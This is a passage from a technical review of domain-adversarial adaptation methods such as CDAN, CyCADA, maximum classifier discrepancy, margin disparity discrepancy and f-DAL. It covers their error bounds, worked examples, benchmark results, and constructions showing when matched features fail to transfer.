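Only scores in the same column are comparable. ResNet-50, a newer and deeper network, did better on Office without any adaptation than AlexNet did with DANN.

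These were leading results in 2018. Long and colleagues took some of the baseline scores from earlier papers, so part of CDAN's lead may come from differences in training. Researchers later examined whether such leads hold when methods are tuned equally. CDAN's lead over DANN was uneven. On Office with ResNet-50, more than four-fifths of it came from Amazon to webcam and Amazon to SLR, where CDAN gained 11.1 and 10.1 points. It gained only 0.6 points from webcam to Amazon and 1.9 from SLR to Amazon. The source-only model was least accurate on these last two tasks, which fits the idea that wrong predictions limit CDAN's gains, but six tasks are too few to establish it.

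The method is still in use. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recordings, with different recording devices as the domains.

### Translating the images as well

*CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017) added pixel-level alignment. The method trains one network to turn source images into target-style images and another to do the reverse, each against a discriminator that takes whole images as input. A cycle loss penalizes differences between an image and its round-trip translation, and a semantic loss penalizes translations that change the output of a source-trained classifier. The label predictor then trains on the translated source images with their original labels, while a further discriminator aligns the features. With the cycle loss alone, an SVHN house number could become a convincing MNIST image of a different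 digit and still translate back to the original. Translation with the semantic loss raised accuracy on MNIST from 67.1% to 70.3%, and adding feature alignment raised it to 90.4%. For a network trained on street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested on Cityscapes, CyCADA raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 54.0% to 83.6%, close to the 93.1% of a network trained on Cityscapes labels. Large, common classes such as road dominate that figure. The average overlap between predicted and true regions, which counts all 19 classes equally, rose from 17.9% to 35.4%, compared with 60.3% for the network trained on Cityscapes, and the overlap for bicycles stayed at zero.

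## 2018–2021: training on the disagreement between classifiers

A discriminator responds to any difference between source and target features, even one that does not affect the predicted class. The HΔH-divergence in the 2010 bound depends only on how often two classifiers disagree in each domain. Three methods therefore replaced the discriminator with classifiers that disagree, which brings training closer to this divergence.

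### Maximum classifier discrepancy

Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, attached two label predictors to one feature extractor. The predictors start from different random weights and turn the same features into two vectors of class probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With $K$ classes, the discrepancy between them is

$$d(p_1,p_2) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_{1k}-p_{2k}|$$

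Training repeats three steps:

1. Fit the extractor and both predictors to the labelled source examples.
2. Freeze the extractor. Train the predictors to minimise the source label loss minus the average discrepancy on target examples, so that they disagree on the target while still classifying the source correctly.
3. Freeze the predictors. Train the extractor to minimise the discrepancy on the target examples, with $n$ updates on each batch.

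For one target digit, the probabilities of a 3, a 5 and an 8 might change as follows, with the other seven classes at zero:

| After step | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Sum of differences | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.85 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

With ten classes, the discrepancy can be at most 0.2. After step 3, both predictors favour a 3, but the discrepancy would be just as low if they both favoured an 8.

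The earlier example with threshold rules shows what step 2 adds. Here the source is the parts of the interval below 0.25 and above 0.75, with a different label on each, and the target is the whole interval. Two rules fitted only to the source might both end up near 0.5 and agree on almost every target input. Step 2 pushes them apart to 0.25 and 0.75, the pair whose disagreement differs most between source and target. Step 3 then moves the features of the inputs they disagree on towards those of the source.

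Saito and colleagues use the same reasoning to connect their method with the HΔH-divergence. If both predictors are accurate on the source, they rarely disagree there, so only their disagreement on the target matters. They also state that the H-divergence is an upper bound on the HΔH-divergence, but the inequality is reversed for any class that contains a constant classifier, including the threshold rules.

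### Results and ablations

The last column of this table gives the best result over $n$ = 2, 3 and 4. VisDA contains 152,397 rendered images of 3D models and 55,388 photographs, in 12 classes. The score for street scenes is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Maximum classifier discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 67.1% | 71.1% | 96.2% |
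| USPS → MNIST | 63.4% | 73.0% | 94.1% |
| Synthetic → real road signs | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| VisDA, rendered → real objects | 52.4% | 57.4% | 71.9% |
| Grand Theft Auto V → Cityscapes | 22.2% | 32.8% | 39.7% |

The improvement in adapting from SVHN to MNIST is large, but Saito and colleagues took DANN's scores for digits and road signs from earlier papers. Their own network also had batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer. Even without adaptation, it reached 67.1% on MNIST, compared with 54.9% for the source-only network of Ganin and colleagues.

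The VisDA comparison is fairer because every method used the same network and the same extra loss, which spreads target predictions across the classes. However, the DANN score was measured after one pass through the data, and the new method's score after ten. DANN was worse than the source-only model on five of the 12 classes, including plants, where its accuracy was 51.9% compared with 81.0% for the source-only model. With $n$ = 4, the new method was better than the source-only model on every class.

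The number of extractor updates had little effect on accuracy from SVHN to MNIST, which rose from 94.2% with two updates to 96.2% with four and then levelled off. Removing the source label loss from step 2 lowered accuracy sharply, which makes sense because the predictors can then disagree by getting worse at the task. Using squared differences instead of absolute ones did not work well.

Saito and colleagues also tried putting a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the predictors, so that a single update replaced the three separate steps. The overlap on Cityscapes was 39.9%, about the same as with three steps. When the source was Synthia, another collection of computer-generated street scenes, the overlap fell from 37.3% to 34.8%.

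### Fixing one classifier

The HΔH-divergence takes the worst pair of classifiers, and neither of them needs to resemble the one in use. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, noted that such a search is hard to carry out and may end far from the best classifier. It is also wider than necessary. The proof of the 2010 bound compares the learned classifier $h$ only with the best joint classifier $h^*$. Since $h$ is known, only the other classifier has to vary:

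$$d_{h,\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T) = \sup_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left(\Pr_T[h'(x)\neq h(x)]-\Pr_S[h'(x)\neq h(x)]\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the disparity discrepancy. It can replace $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ in the bound and is never larger. In the interval example, suppose $h$ has a threshold of 0.5. No other threshold rule can disagree with it on more than a quarter of the target without also disagreeing on the source, and the disparity discrepancy is 0.25. If the correct threshold is 0.75, $h$ gets 25% of the target wrong, which is the maximum under the new bound, compared with 50% under the 2010 bound.

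They next switch to a margin loss. Neural networks output a score for each class, and a classifier tends to generalise better when the correct class outscores the others by a wide margin. For a scoring function $f$, the margin of an example with label $y$ is half the difference between the score for $y$ and the highest score for any other class. The margin loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value $\rho$, and stays at 0 after that. If the correct class scores 3 and the runner-up 2, the margin is 0.5 and the loss with $\rho = 1$ is also 0.5.

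To compare two scoring functions $f'$ and $f$, Zhang and colleagues compute the margin loss of $f'$ with the classes predicted by $f$ as the labels. The margin disparity discrepancy, $d^{(\rho)}_f$, is the largest amount by which this loss on the target can exceed the loss on the source, over all choices of $f'$. The bound becomes

$$\varepsilon_T(f)\;\le\;\varepsilon^{(\rho)}_S(f)+d^{(\rho)}_f(D_S,D_T)+\lambda_\rho$$

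where $\varepsilon^{(\rho)}_S$ is the margin loss on the source and $\lambda_\rho$ is the smallest sum of source and target margin losses that any single scoring function can reach. Margin loss is never lower than the error rate, so $\lambda_\rho$ is at least as large as $\lambda^*$.

The margin helps in the finite-sample version of the bound, where a larger $\rho$ shrinks the complexity terms. As in the 2010 bound, these terms are far too large to be useful for a real network. One of them multiplies the complexity by $2k^2/\rho$ for $k$ classes, which is 1,922 for the 31 classes in Office with $\rho = 1$.

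### Gradient reversal with an auxiliary predictor

The margin loss is flat for most margins and gives little gradient, so the algorithm uses logarithms instead. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the auxiliary predictor $f'$ gives to whichever class the main predictor $f$ has chosen. The auxiliary predictor maximises

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_S[\log q(x)]+\mathbb{E}_T[\log(1-q(x))]$$

with $\gamma = e^\rho$. It therefore learns to agree with the main predictor on source examples and to disagree on target examples.

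Suppose the main predictor classifies one source digit and one target digit as 3s, and the auxiliary predictor gives a 3 a probability of 0.9 in both cases. With $\gamma = 4$, the source digit contributes a loss of 4 × 0.105 = 0.42 and the target digit a loss of 2.30. The auxiliary predictor can reduce its loss most by lowering its probability for the target digit. A gradient reversal layer below it makes the extractor change the target features to raise that probability, so that the two predictors agree again.

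The main predictor gets no gradient from this loss because its chosen class changes in jumps, so it learns only from the source labels. In the theoretical problem, both the extractor and the main predictor reduce the discrepancy, but in practice only the extractor does.

On Office with ResNet-50, this method averaged 88.9%, compared with 82.2% for DANN. On Office-Home, the averages were 68.1% and 57.6%. Zhang and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ on Office. Accuracy rose from 87.6% at $\gamma = 1$, where the margin is zero, to a peak of 88.9% at $\gamma = 4$, then fell to 88.6% at $\gamma = 6$. The margin therefore accounts for only 1.3 of the 6.7 points by which the method beat DANN.

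### f-DAL and DANN as a special case

Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, extended the argument to f-divergences. Each f-divergence comes from a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$:

$$D_\phi(p_s\Vert p_t)=\sum_f p_t(f)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p_s(f)}{p_t(f)}\right)$$

Choosing $\phi(x)=(x-1)^2$ gives the Pearson χ² divergence. When 80% of source digits and 30% of target digits have a bar, the divergence equals 0.5²/0.3 + 0.5²/0.7 = 1.19.

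An adversarial method needs the same quantity as a maximum over functions $c$ that a network can represent:

$$D_\phi(p_s\Vert p_t)=\max_c\;\mathbb{E}_S[c(f)]-\mathbb{E}_T[\phi^*(c(f))],\qquad \phi^*(t)=\max_x\,\{xt-\phi(x)\}$$

For χ², $\phi^*(t)=t^2/4+t$, and the best $c$ in the example is 3.33 for a digit with a bar and −1.43 for one without.

In f-DAL, the auxiliary predictor supplies $c$. It has one output per class, and the algorithm uses only the output for the class the main predictor predicts. This amounts to a separate discriminator for each predicted class, with shared hidden layers. As in CDAN, a target 3 that the main predictor misclassifies as an 8 ends up with features like those of the source 8s.

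If the main predictor always chose the same class, the algorithm would use only one output of the auxiliary predictor, which would then be an ordinary discriminator. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this is exactly DANN. Acuna and colleagues conclude that DANN wrongly ignores the label predictor, and they describe f-DAL with the same divergence as the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues' training objective is another special case of f-DAL, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence weighted by $\gamma$. Total variation, for which $\phi^*(t)=t$ on the relevant range, recovers the 2010 bound.

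| Method | Digits | Amazon reviews | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 93.3% | 76.3% | 82.2% | 57.6% |
| Margin disparity discrepancy | 96.3% | – | 88.9% | 68.1% |
| f-DAL, Jensen–Shannon | 96.6% | 80.0% | 88.8% | 66.8% |
| f-DAL, Pearson χ² | 96.3% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 68.3% |

Adding one output per class while keeping DANN's Jensen–Shannon divergence raises the score on Office by 6.6 points. Switching the divergence to χ² adds only 0.4 more. Acuna and colleagues found no significant difference between the weighted and unweighted Jensen–Shannon versions (p = 0.89), so they see no reason to tune the weight $\gamma$.

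f-DAL's advantage over DANN was significant on every benchmark except digits under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods across tasks. The digits benchmark has only two tasks, too few for the test to give a p-value below 0.5. On Office, f-DAL won all six tasks, which gives the lowest p-value possible with six tasks, 0.031.

The test cannot correct for differences in training. The DANN scores for Office and Office-Home match those that Long and colleagues reported three years earlier, so they probably come from that paper. The method of Zhang and colleagues with $\gamma = 1$ has almost the same objective as f-DAL with Jensen–Shannon, yet the two papers report 87.6% and 88.8% on Office. That difference is about as large as the whole effect of the margin, so implementation clearly matters at this scale.

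### How close training comes to the bound

All three papers present their methods as closer to the theory than DANN is. The table lists the divergence term in each bound next to what training optimises.

| Method | Term in the bound | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum classifier discrepancy | Largest gap in disagreement between the domains, over all pairs | Absolute difference in probabilities, on the target only, between two trained predictors |
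| Margin disparity discrepancy | Largest gap in margin loss, with one predictor fixed | Weighted logarithmic loss of one trained auxiliary predictor |
| f-DAL | Largest absolute difference between two average losses, with one predictor fixed | The difference without the absolute value, for one trained auxiliary predictor |

Each method replaces the supremum with gradient descent on one or two networks. Like DANN's discriminator, these networks lag behind the features as they change. A low discrepancy may mean that the domains match, or that the auxiliary predictor does not detect where they differ.

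Zhang and colleagues checked whether their auxiliary predictor could find large discrepancies by training it without an opposing extractor. The measured discrepancy soon reached its maximum of 1. This supports their choice of loss, but a flexible network may reach high values regardless of the domains. When Lee and colleagues compared two sets of MNIST images, holding a source-trained classifier fixed barely helped, and the small neural network still gave an estimate of 0.845. Fixing one classifier makes the search easier but doesn't stop the other from memorising the sample.

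A deeper problem with calling f-DAL a correction of DANN is that, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ideal versions of the two minimise the same quantity. Acuna and colleagues prove that if the auxiliary predictor can output any value for any feature vector, the maximum of its objective equals the full f-divergence between the feature distributions, whatever classes the main predictor chooses. If one output per class helps, it must be because real auxiliary networks are limited and imperfectly trained, and the bound does not explain why those limits should favour f-DAL.

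The f-DAL theory also contains an error, which *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Mao, 2024) set out to repair. Acuna and colleagues state that their discrepancy never exceeds the corresponding f-divergence, but the absolute value in its definition makes this false. Suppose the two domains are identical and the auxiliary classifier disagrees with the main one on every input, so the loss is always 1. With χ², the discrepancy is at least |1 − (1/4 + 1)| = 0.25, although the divergence is 0. With a loss of 10, the same calculation gives 25. The proof of the bound requires the absolute value, but the algorithm leaves it out. When Wang and Mao restored it, the estimate exploded during training.

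Their own version removes the absolute value from the theory too, and lets the loss be rescaled and shifted before the comparison. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another f-divergence, and a loss between 0 and 1, the resulting bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\sqrt{2D^{h,\mathcal{H}}_{KL}}+\lambda^*$$

A discrepancy of 0.02 therefore adds 20 percentage points. Their best variant reached 90.1% on Office and 70.2% on Office-Home. The f-DAL results they compared against, 89.5% and 68.5%, take the better of two divergences on each task. Optimising the scale during training, as the theory suggests, gave no improvement over leaving it at 1.

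Each of these bounds still contains the best joint error $\lambda^*$ or a similar term, which cannot be measured without target labels. Acuna and colleagues explicitly assume that it is negligible. In the interval example, $\lambda^*$ starts at 0. Suppose the extractor spreads target inputs between 0.25 and 0.5 evenly over the lower piece of the source, and those between 0.5 and 0.75 evenly over the upper piece. The two feature distributions then match, and all the discrepancies between threshold rules vanish. But if the correct threshold is 0.75, a quarter of the target now has the wrong label, and $\lambda^*$ has risen to 25%.

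Lee and colleagues used target labels to measure a related term on real images. A network trained on MNIST-M disagreed with one trained on labelled SVHN digits on 60% of the SVHN images. Their bound avoids the supremum by comparing only two chosen classifiers, but it still includes a term of this kind.

Some later bounds replace $\lambda^*$ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this difference isn't well defined where the domains don't overlap, because nothing determines the source labels for inputs that never occur in the source. They instead compare the labels of nearby source and target examples, which gives a quantity one can estimate from a sample if the target examples have labels.

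## 2018–2019: why matched features and low source error do not suffice

Domain-adversarial training lowers the source error and the distance between source and target features, both of which can be measured without target labels. In 2019, two concurrent papers showed that both quantities can reach zero while the classifier gets every target example wrong. Zhao and colleagues gave an example with one input variable, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gave an example with two input variables. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) had already made a related argument about very flexible feature extractors.

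### An alignment that reverses the labels

In the example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 for source inputs above −0.5 and target inputs below 1.5, and 0 for all others. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere" is correct in both domains, so the best joint error $\lambda^*$ is 0 for any class that contains this rule.

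Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0\end{cases}$$

Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can do better than chance. But the labels now conflict:

| Feature | Source input and label | Target input and label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.75, label 0 | 1.25, label 1 |
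| 0.75 | −0.25, label 1 | 1.75, label 0 |

The same happens at every other feature value except the midpoint. Whatever the label predictor $h$ outputs for a value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every $h$

$$\varepsilon_S(h\circ g)+\varepsilon_T(h\circ g)=1$$

The best joint error has risen from 0 to 1, and a predictor that makes no source errors gets the whole target wrong.

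The 2010 bound still holds. Before the alignment, two interval rules can agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1 and $\lambda^*$ is 0. Afterwards the divergence is 0 and $\lambda^*$ is 1. The two terms add up to 1 in both cases, but the alignment has moved the whole sum from the divergence, which a discriminator can measure, to $\lambda^*$, which it can't.

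An extractor that mapped each target input $x$ to $2-x$ instead of $x-1$ would have worked. The features would match just as well and the source error would be the same, but the source and target labels would agree at every feature value. The training objective has the same value for both extractors, although the target error is 0% with $2-x$ and 100% with $x-1$.

Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces $\lambda^*$ with the average difference between the two labelling rules, $f_S$ and $f_T$. For classifiers that answer 0 or 1, it is

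$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\min\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\;\mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\}$$

The last term is 1 after the alignment. They give its value before the alignment as ½, but this depends on applying each rule's formula outside its own domain. The interval rule describes the labels of both domains, so using it for both would make the term 0. Chen and Xia later criticised this ambiguity. The proof also needs both labelling rules to belong to $\mathcal{H}$, a condition missing from the theorem. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the rule "always 0", the divergence is 0. The bound then fails when every source label is 0 and every target label is 1, even if a single labelling rule covers both domains.

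### Two features that look equally good

Johansson and colleagues place the inputs in a square, with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. In both domains, the label is 1 if $x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The source fills two opposite quadrants of the square and the target fills the other two.

| Quadrant | Domain | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Source | Negative | Positive | 1 |
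| Lower right | Source | Positive | Negative | 0 |
| Upper right | Target | Positive | Positive | 1 |
| Lower left | Target | Negative | Negative | 0 |

The extractor may keep only one coordinate. Each coordinate on its own is uniform between −1 and 1 in both domains, so either choice matches the features perfectly. Each also allows a perfect source classifier: "1 if $x_2$ is positive" or "1 if $x_1$ is negative". On the target, the first rule is always right and the second always wrong. (The printed example uses "positive" for both coordinates, which would get every source point wrong with $x_1$, and it attaches the target error of 1 to $x_2$.)

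The earlier example of digits with a bar and a stroke has the same structure. When the label predictor has access to both features, the HΔH-divergence is as large as possible, which is a warning. Once the extractor drops one feature, the divergence is 0 and the warning disappears, even if the extractor dropped the wrong feature and $\lambda^*$ is 1.

In this example, some invariant feature supports a perfect classifier in both domains. Johansson and colleagues point out that domain-adversarial training needs this strong assumption to succeed, but that it isn't enough. The data fit both rules equally well, as with the alternating points in the earlier impossibility result, so no method could choose between them.

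### Information that the extractor discards

Researchers had often cited the 2010 bound to justify learning invariant features. Johansson and colleagues object that the bound holds for one fixed extractor at a time. Fixing the extractor leaves only the classifiers that a label predictor can build from its features. With fewer classifiers, the largest disagreement, and so the divergence, can only fall or stay the same, while the best joint error, $\lambda^*$, can only rise or stay the same. Training searches over extractors with an objective that includes the divergence but not $\lambda^*$.

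The rise comes from inputs that the extractor merges. The probability of a label given a feature value $z$ is an average over all the inputs that the extractor $\phi$ turns into $z$, weighted by how common each one is in the domain:

$$p_T(y\mid z)=\frac{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z}p(y\mid x)\,p_T(x)}{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z}p_T(x)}$$

Under covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both domains, but the weights differ. In the four-quadrant example, inputs with $x_1=-0.5$ always have a positive $x_2$ and the label 1 in the source domain, but a negative $x_2$ and the label 0 in the target domain. Keeping only $x_1$ turns covariate shift between inputs into conditional shift between features. Only an invertible extractor, which never merges two inputs, rules this out for every pair of domains.

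Johansson and colleagues measure the damage as the difference between the actual target loss and the loss that the same target features would give if their labels followed the source's pattern:

$$\eta=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim T}\left[\mathbb{E}_{p_T(y\mid z)}\,\ell(f(z),y)-\mathbb{E}_{p_S(y\mid z)}\,\ell(f(z),y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the label predictor and $\ell$ is the loss. With the source-trained rule, $\eta$ is 1 if the extractor keeps $x_1$ and 0 if it keeps $x_2$. Both choices discard a coordinate, so the difference depends on whether the lost information was needed equally in the two domains. A learner can't compute $\eta$ without target labels.

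One suggested remedy is to keep the extractor close to invertible, for instance by also training it so that the input can be reconstructed from its features. This conflicts with the aim of matching features, because a fully invertible extractor cannot make separate domains overlap. Reconstruction also might not prevent the failure in the first example. The extractor there merges source inputs with target inputs but never merges two inputs from the same domain, so a decoder that knew the domain could reconstruct every input exactly.

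### Extractors with unlimited freedom

Both examples use bad extractors chosen by hand. Shu and colleagues showed that many bad extractors exist if the extractor can represent any function and the two domains share no inputs. Such an extractor can map source images and target images to features independently of each other.

Their construction has two classes. It gives the feature 1 to every source input that the best source classifier labels 1, and the feature 0 to the rest. It then gives the feature 1 to any set of target inputs with the same total probability as the source inputs labeled 1, and the feature 0 to the remaining target inputs. The features match and the source error is as low as it can be, whichever target set is chosen. If half the examples in each domain belong to each class, the chosen set could contain exactly the target inputs that should be labeled 0, and every target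 input would then be mislabeled.

The number of ways to pair classes incorrectly grows with the number of classes. With ten equally common digits, a feature extractor can pair the source digits with the target digits in 3,628,800 ways, only one of which is correct. This count includes only extractors that keep each class together.

Shu and colleagues show that matching the features does not reduce the HΔH-divergence between the original inputs, even if it rules out many classifiers. Two extractors of this kind can agree on the source and make opposite choices on the target. Both match the features, but the resulting classifiers never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so the divergence stays at its maximum of 2. One can therefore apply the bound to a single extractor, where $\lambda^*$ may be large, or to all the extractors that match the features, where the divergence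 is as large as possible.

Shu and colleagues looked for the effect in a real network trained to adapt from MNIST to SVHN. They attached DANN's discriminator at different depths. Attaching it later puts more layers in the feature extractor. They estimated the Jensen–Shannon divergence by training a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell the domains apart.

| Layers between the discriminator's input and the final output | Estimated divergence | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
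|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.644 | 99.0% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 0.486 | 99.2% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 0.235 | 99.3% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 97.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 0.036 | 94.8% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 98.6% | 35.0% |

The table leaves out two depths at which training was unstable. In the last row, both measurable quantities look excellent, with almost no detectable difference between the domains and 98.6% accuracy on the source, but target accuracy is 35.0%, below the 40.9% of a source-only model. The best target accuracy came with features that a linear classifier could still separate fairly well. However, the measured divergence is only a lower estimate, and the features in the lower rows may differ in ways that logistic regression misses.

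Shu and colleagues concluded that domain-adversarial training needs a further constraint. Their method, VADA, also penalizes decision boundaries that pass through dense groups of target examples.

### When the classes occur in different proportions

The examples so far show failures that can happen, but some error is unavoidable if the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains. Zhao and colleagues proved this for two classes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms, which makes the divergence 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its square root, $d_{JS}$, obeys the triangle inequality. $Y$ denotes the correct labels, $\hat Y$ the predicted labels and $Z$ the features.

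The predicted labels are a function of the features, and applying the same function to two distributions cannot move them further apart:

$$d_{JS}(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)\le d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)$$

Going from the correct source labels to the correct target labels by way of the predictions gives

$$d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)\le d_{JS}(Y_S,\hat Y_S)+d_{JS}(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)+d_{JS}(\hat Y_T,Y_T)$$

Within one domain, the squared distance between correct and predicted labels is at most the difference between their shares of positives. A classifier can get the share wrong only by making errors, so this difference is at most the error rate. Therefore

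$$d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}+d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$$

The sum of the two square roots is at most $\sqrt{2(\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T)}$. If the labels are at least as far apart as the features, rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\left(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2$$

Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, and the features match perfectly. The divergence between the label distributions is 0.147, so the joint error is at least 0.073.

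An elementary argument gives a much larger figure. If the features match, the label predictor labels the same share $q$ of examples positive in both domains. Its source error is then at least $|q-0.5|$ and its target error at least $|0.9-q|$, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4. A classifier reaches this minimum if, for instance, it makes no source errors and its only target errors are positives labeled negative, which make up 40% of target examples. With perfectly matched features, this argument always gives at least twice the Jensen–Shannon figure, because the divergence never exceeds the difference between the two shares of positives.

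Zhao and colleagues conclude that, with invariant features and very different label distributions, reducing the source error "will only increase the target error". This claim goes further than the bound, which limits only the sum of the two errors. In the same example, random guessing has an error of 50% in both domains, so moving from it to a source error of 0 and a target error of 40% reduces both.

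Zhao and colleagues extend the result to separate source and target extractors, so it also applies to ADDA. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of classes and to CDAN. Summing CDAN's products over the classes recovers the features, so matching the products perfectly again forces equal predictions.

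The lower bound detects only this cause of failure. In the one-variable example by Zhao and colleagues, half the examples in each domain are positive, so the lower bound on the joint error is 0, although the joint error is 1.

### Requiring overlap instead of equality

Sometimes the domains differ in a harmless way, and forcing their features to match creates the error. Suppose the source contains all ten digits in equal proportions, and the target contains only five of them, also in equal proportions. A good source classifier would do well on the target without any adaptation. But if the features must match, half of the target images have to get the same features as the five missing digits, and a classifier that is perfect on the source would get at least half of the target wrong.

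Johansson and colleagues therefore ask only that the source cover the target. They choose a small threshold $\epsilon$ and count a feature value as covered if its source probability is at least $\epsilon$. Their divergence adds up the target's excess probability over the values that are not covered:

$$d_{supp}=\sum_{z:\,p_S(z)<\epsilon}\max\left(p_T(z)-p_S(z),\,0\right)$$

The bound on the target loss has three terms:

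$$R_T\le\mathbb{E}_S[w(z)\,\ell(f(z),y)]+M\,d_{supp}+\eta$$

The weight $w(z)$ is $p_T(z)/p_S(z)$ for covered values and 1 for the others, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\eta$ is again the damage from discarded information. The bound reweights the source examples on covered values, as older methods for covariate shift do, and assigns the maximum loss $M$ to the others.

In the ten-digit example, suppose each digit has its own feature value and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. Every value is covered, so $d_{supp}$ is 0. The five digits that remain in the target get a weight of 2 and the others get 0. If each digit looks the same in both domains, $\eta$ is also 0 and the bound equals the target error. A discriminator would still find a large difference between the domains, because half of the source features never occur in the target.

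Maximum mean discrepancy can mislead in the same way. Johansson and colleagues drew two pairs of distributions. The source covers all of the target in the first pair but only part of it in the second. The discrepancy was smaller for the second pair, even though only the first contains enough information to learn the target labels. The divergence they proposed was 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

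When the domains don't overlap, as with the original images in MNIST and MNIST-M, $d_{supp}$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. An extractor can make the domains overlap, but $\eta$ may then grow undetected. Johansson and colleagues describe a smoothed version of the divergence that a network could train on, but their experiments test only DANN.

### DANN on digits over time and with missing classes

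Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs of domains from MNIST, USPS and SVHN. The proportions of each digit differ somewhat between these datasets. On each pair, target accuracy rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the decline to training the extractor and discriminator for too long when the class proportions differ.

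To test this, they made the proportions more unequal. In one experiment they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS collection. In another they kept only zeros and ones in both collections and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. The decline was steeper and much larger than the variation between five training runs.

These further experiments fit the explanation better than the first four. Ganin and colleagues had also seen target accuracy fall late in training, and the fall was worse without the discriminator. Zhao and colleagues compare DANN's changing accuracy with a single figure for the source-only model, so their plots don't show how much of the decline would have occurred without adversarial training. The lower bound also doesn't predict how accuracy should change during training.

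In a cleaner design, Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as both source and target, but removed more and more digit classes from the target. The remaining images came from the same collection, so a source-only model should do well throughout. DANN's target error grew steadily as they removed classes. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few classes were missing, but eventually did no better than the source-only model as more were removed.

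They then froze DANN's feature extractor and trained a new label predictor on the target labels. The new predictor was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. DANN's features had therefore kept the target classes apart, and the errors came from where these classes lay relative to the source classes. The experiment doesn't show that $\lambda^*$ was small, because the new predictor did not also have to classify the source correctly. Removing classes also makes the target task easier for a predictor trained on target labels.

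### Whether the failures are typical

The constructions prove that adversarial training can fail even when its objective is fully optimised, but they don't show how often this happens. Shu and colleagues note that their own proof assumes extractors of unlimited capacity and exact optimisation, and that the method's practical success suggests that ordinary convolutional networks and gradient descent provide some of the constraint the proof leaves out. Such a network applies the same filters to source and target images and starts from features that usually put many target images near the correct class. Reversing all the labels would require large, coordinated changes that wouldn't reduce the loss. Nobody had a theory of this constraint in 2018, and Shu and colleagues called it an important open problem.

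Their own comparison gave mixed results for DANN. They first rescaled each image so that every colour channel had the same mean and spread. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are photograph collections that share nine object classes.

| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.9% | 94.6% | +34.7 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4% | 68.3% | −14.1 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9% | 60.6% | +19.7 |
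| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 88.6% | 90.1% | +1.5 |
| Synthetic → real road signs | 86.2% | 97.5% | +11.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0% | 78.1% | +1.1 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 62.7% | +0.1 |

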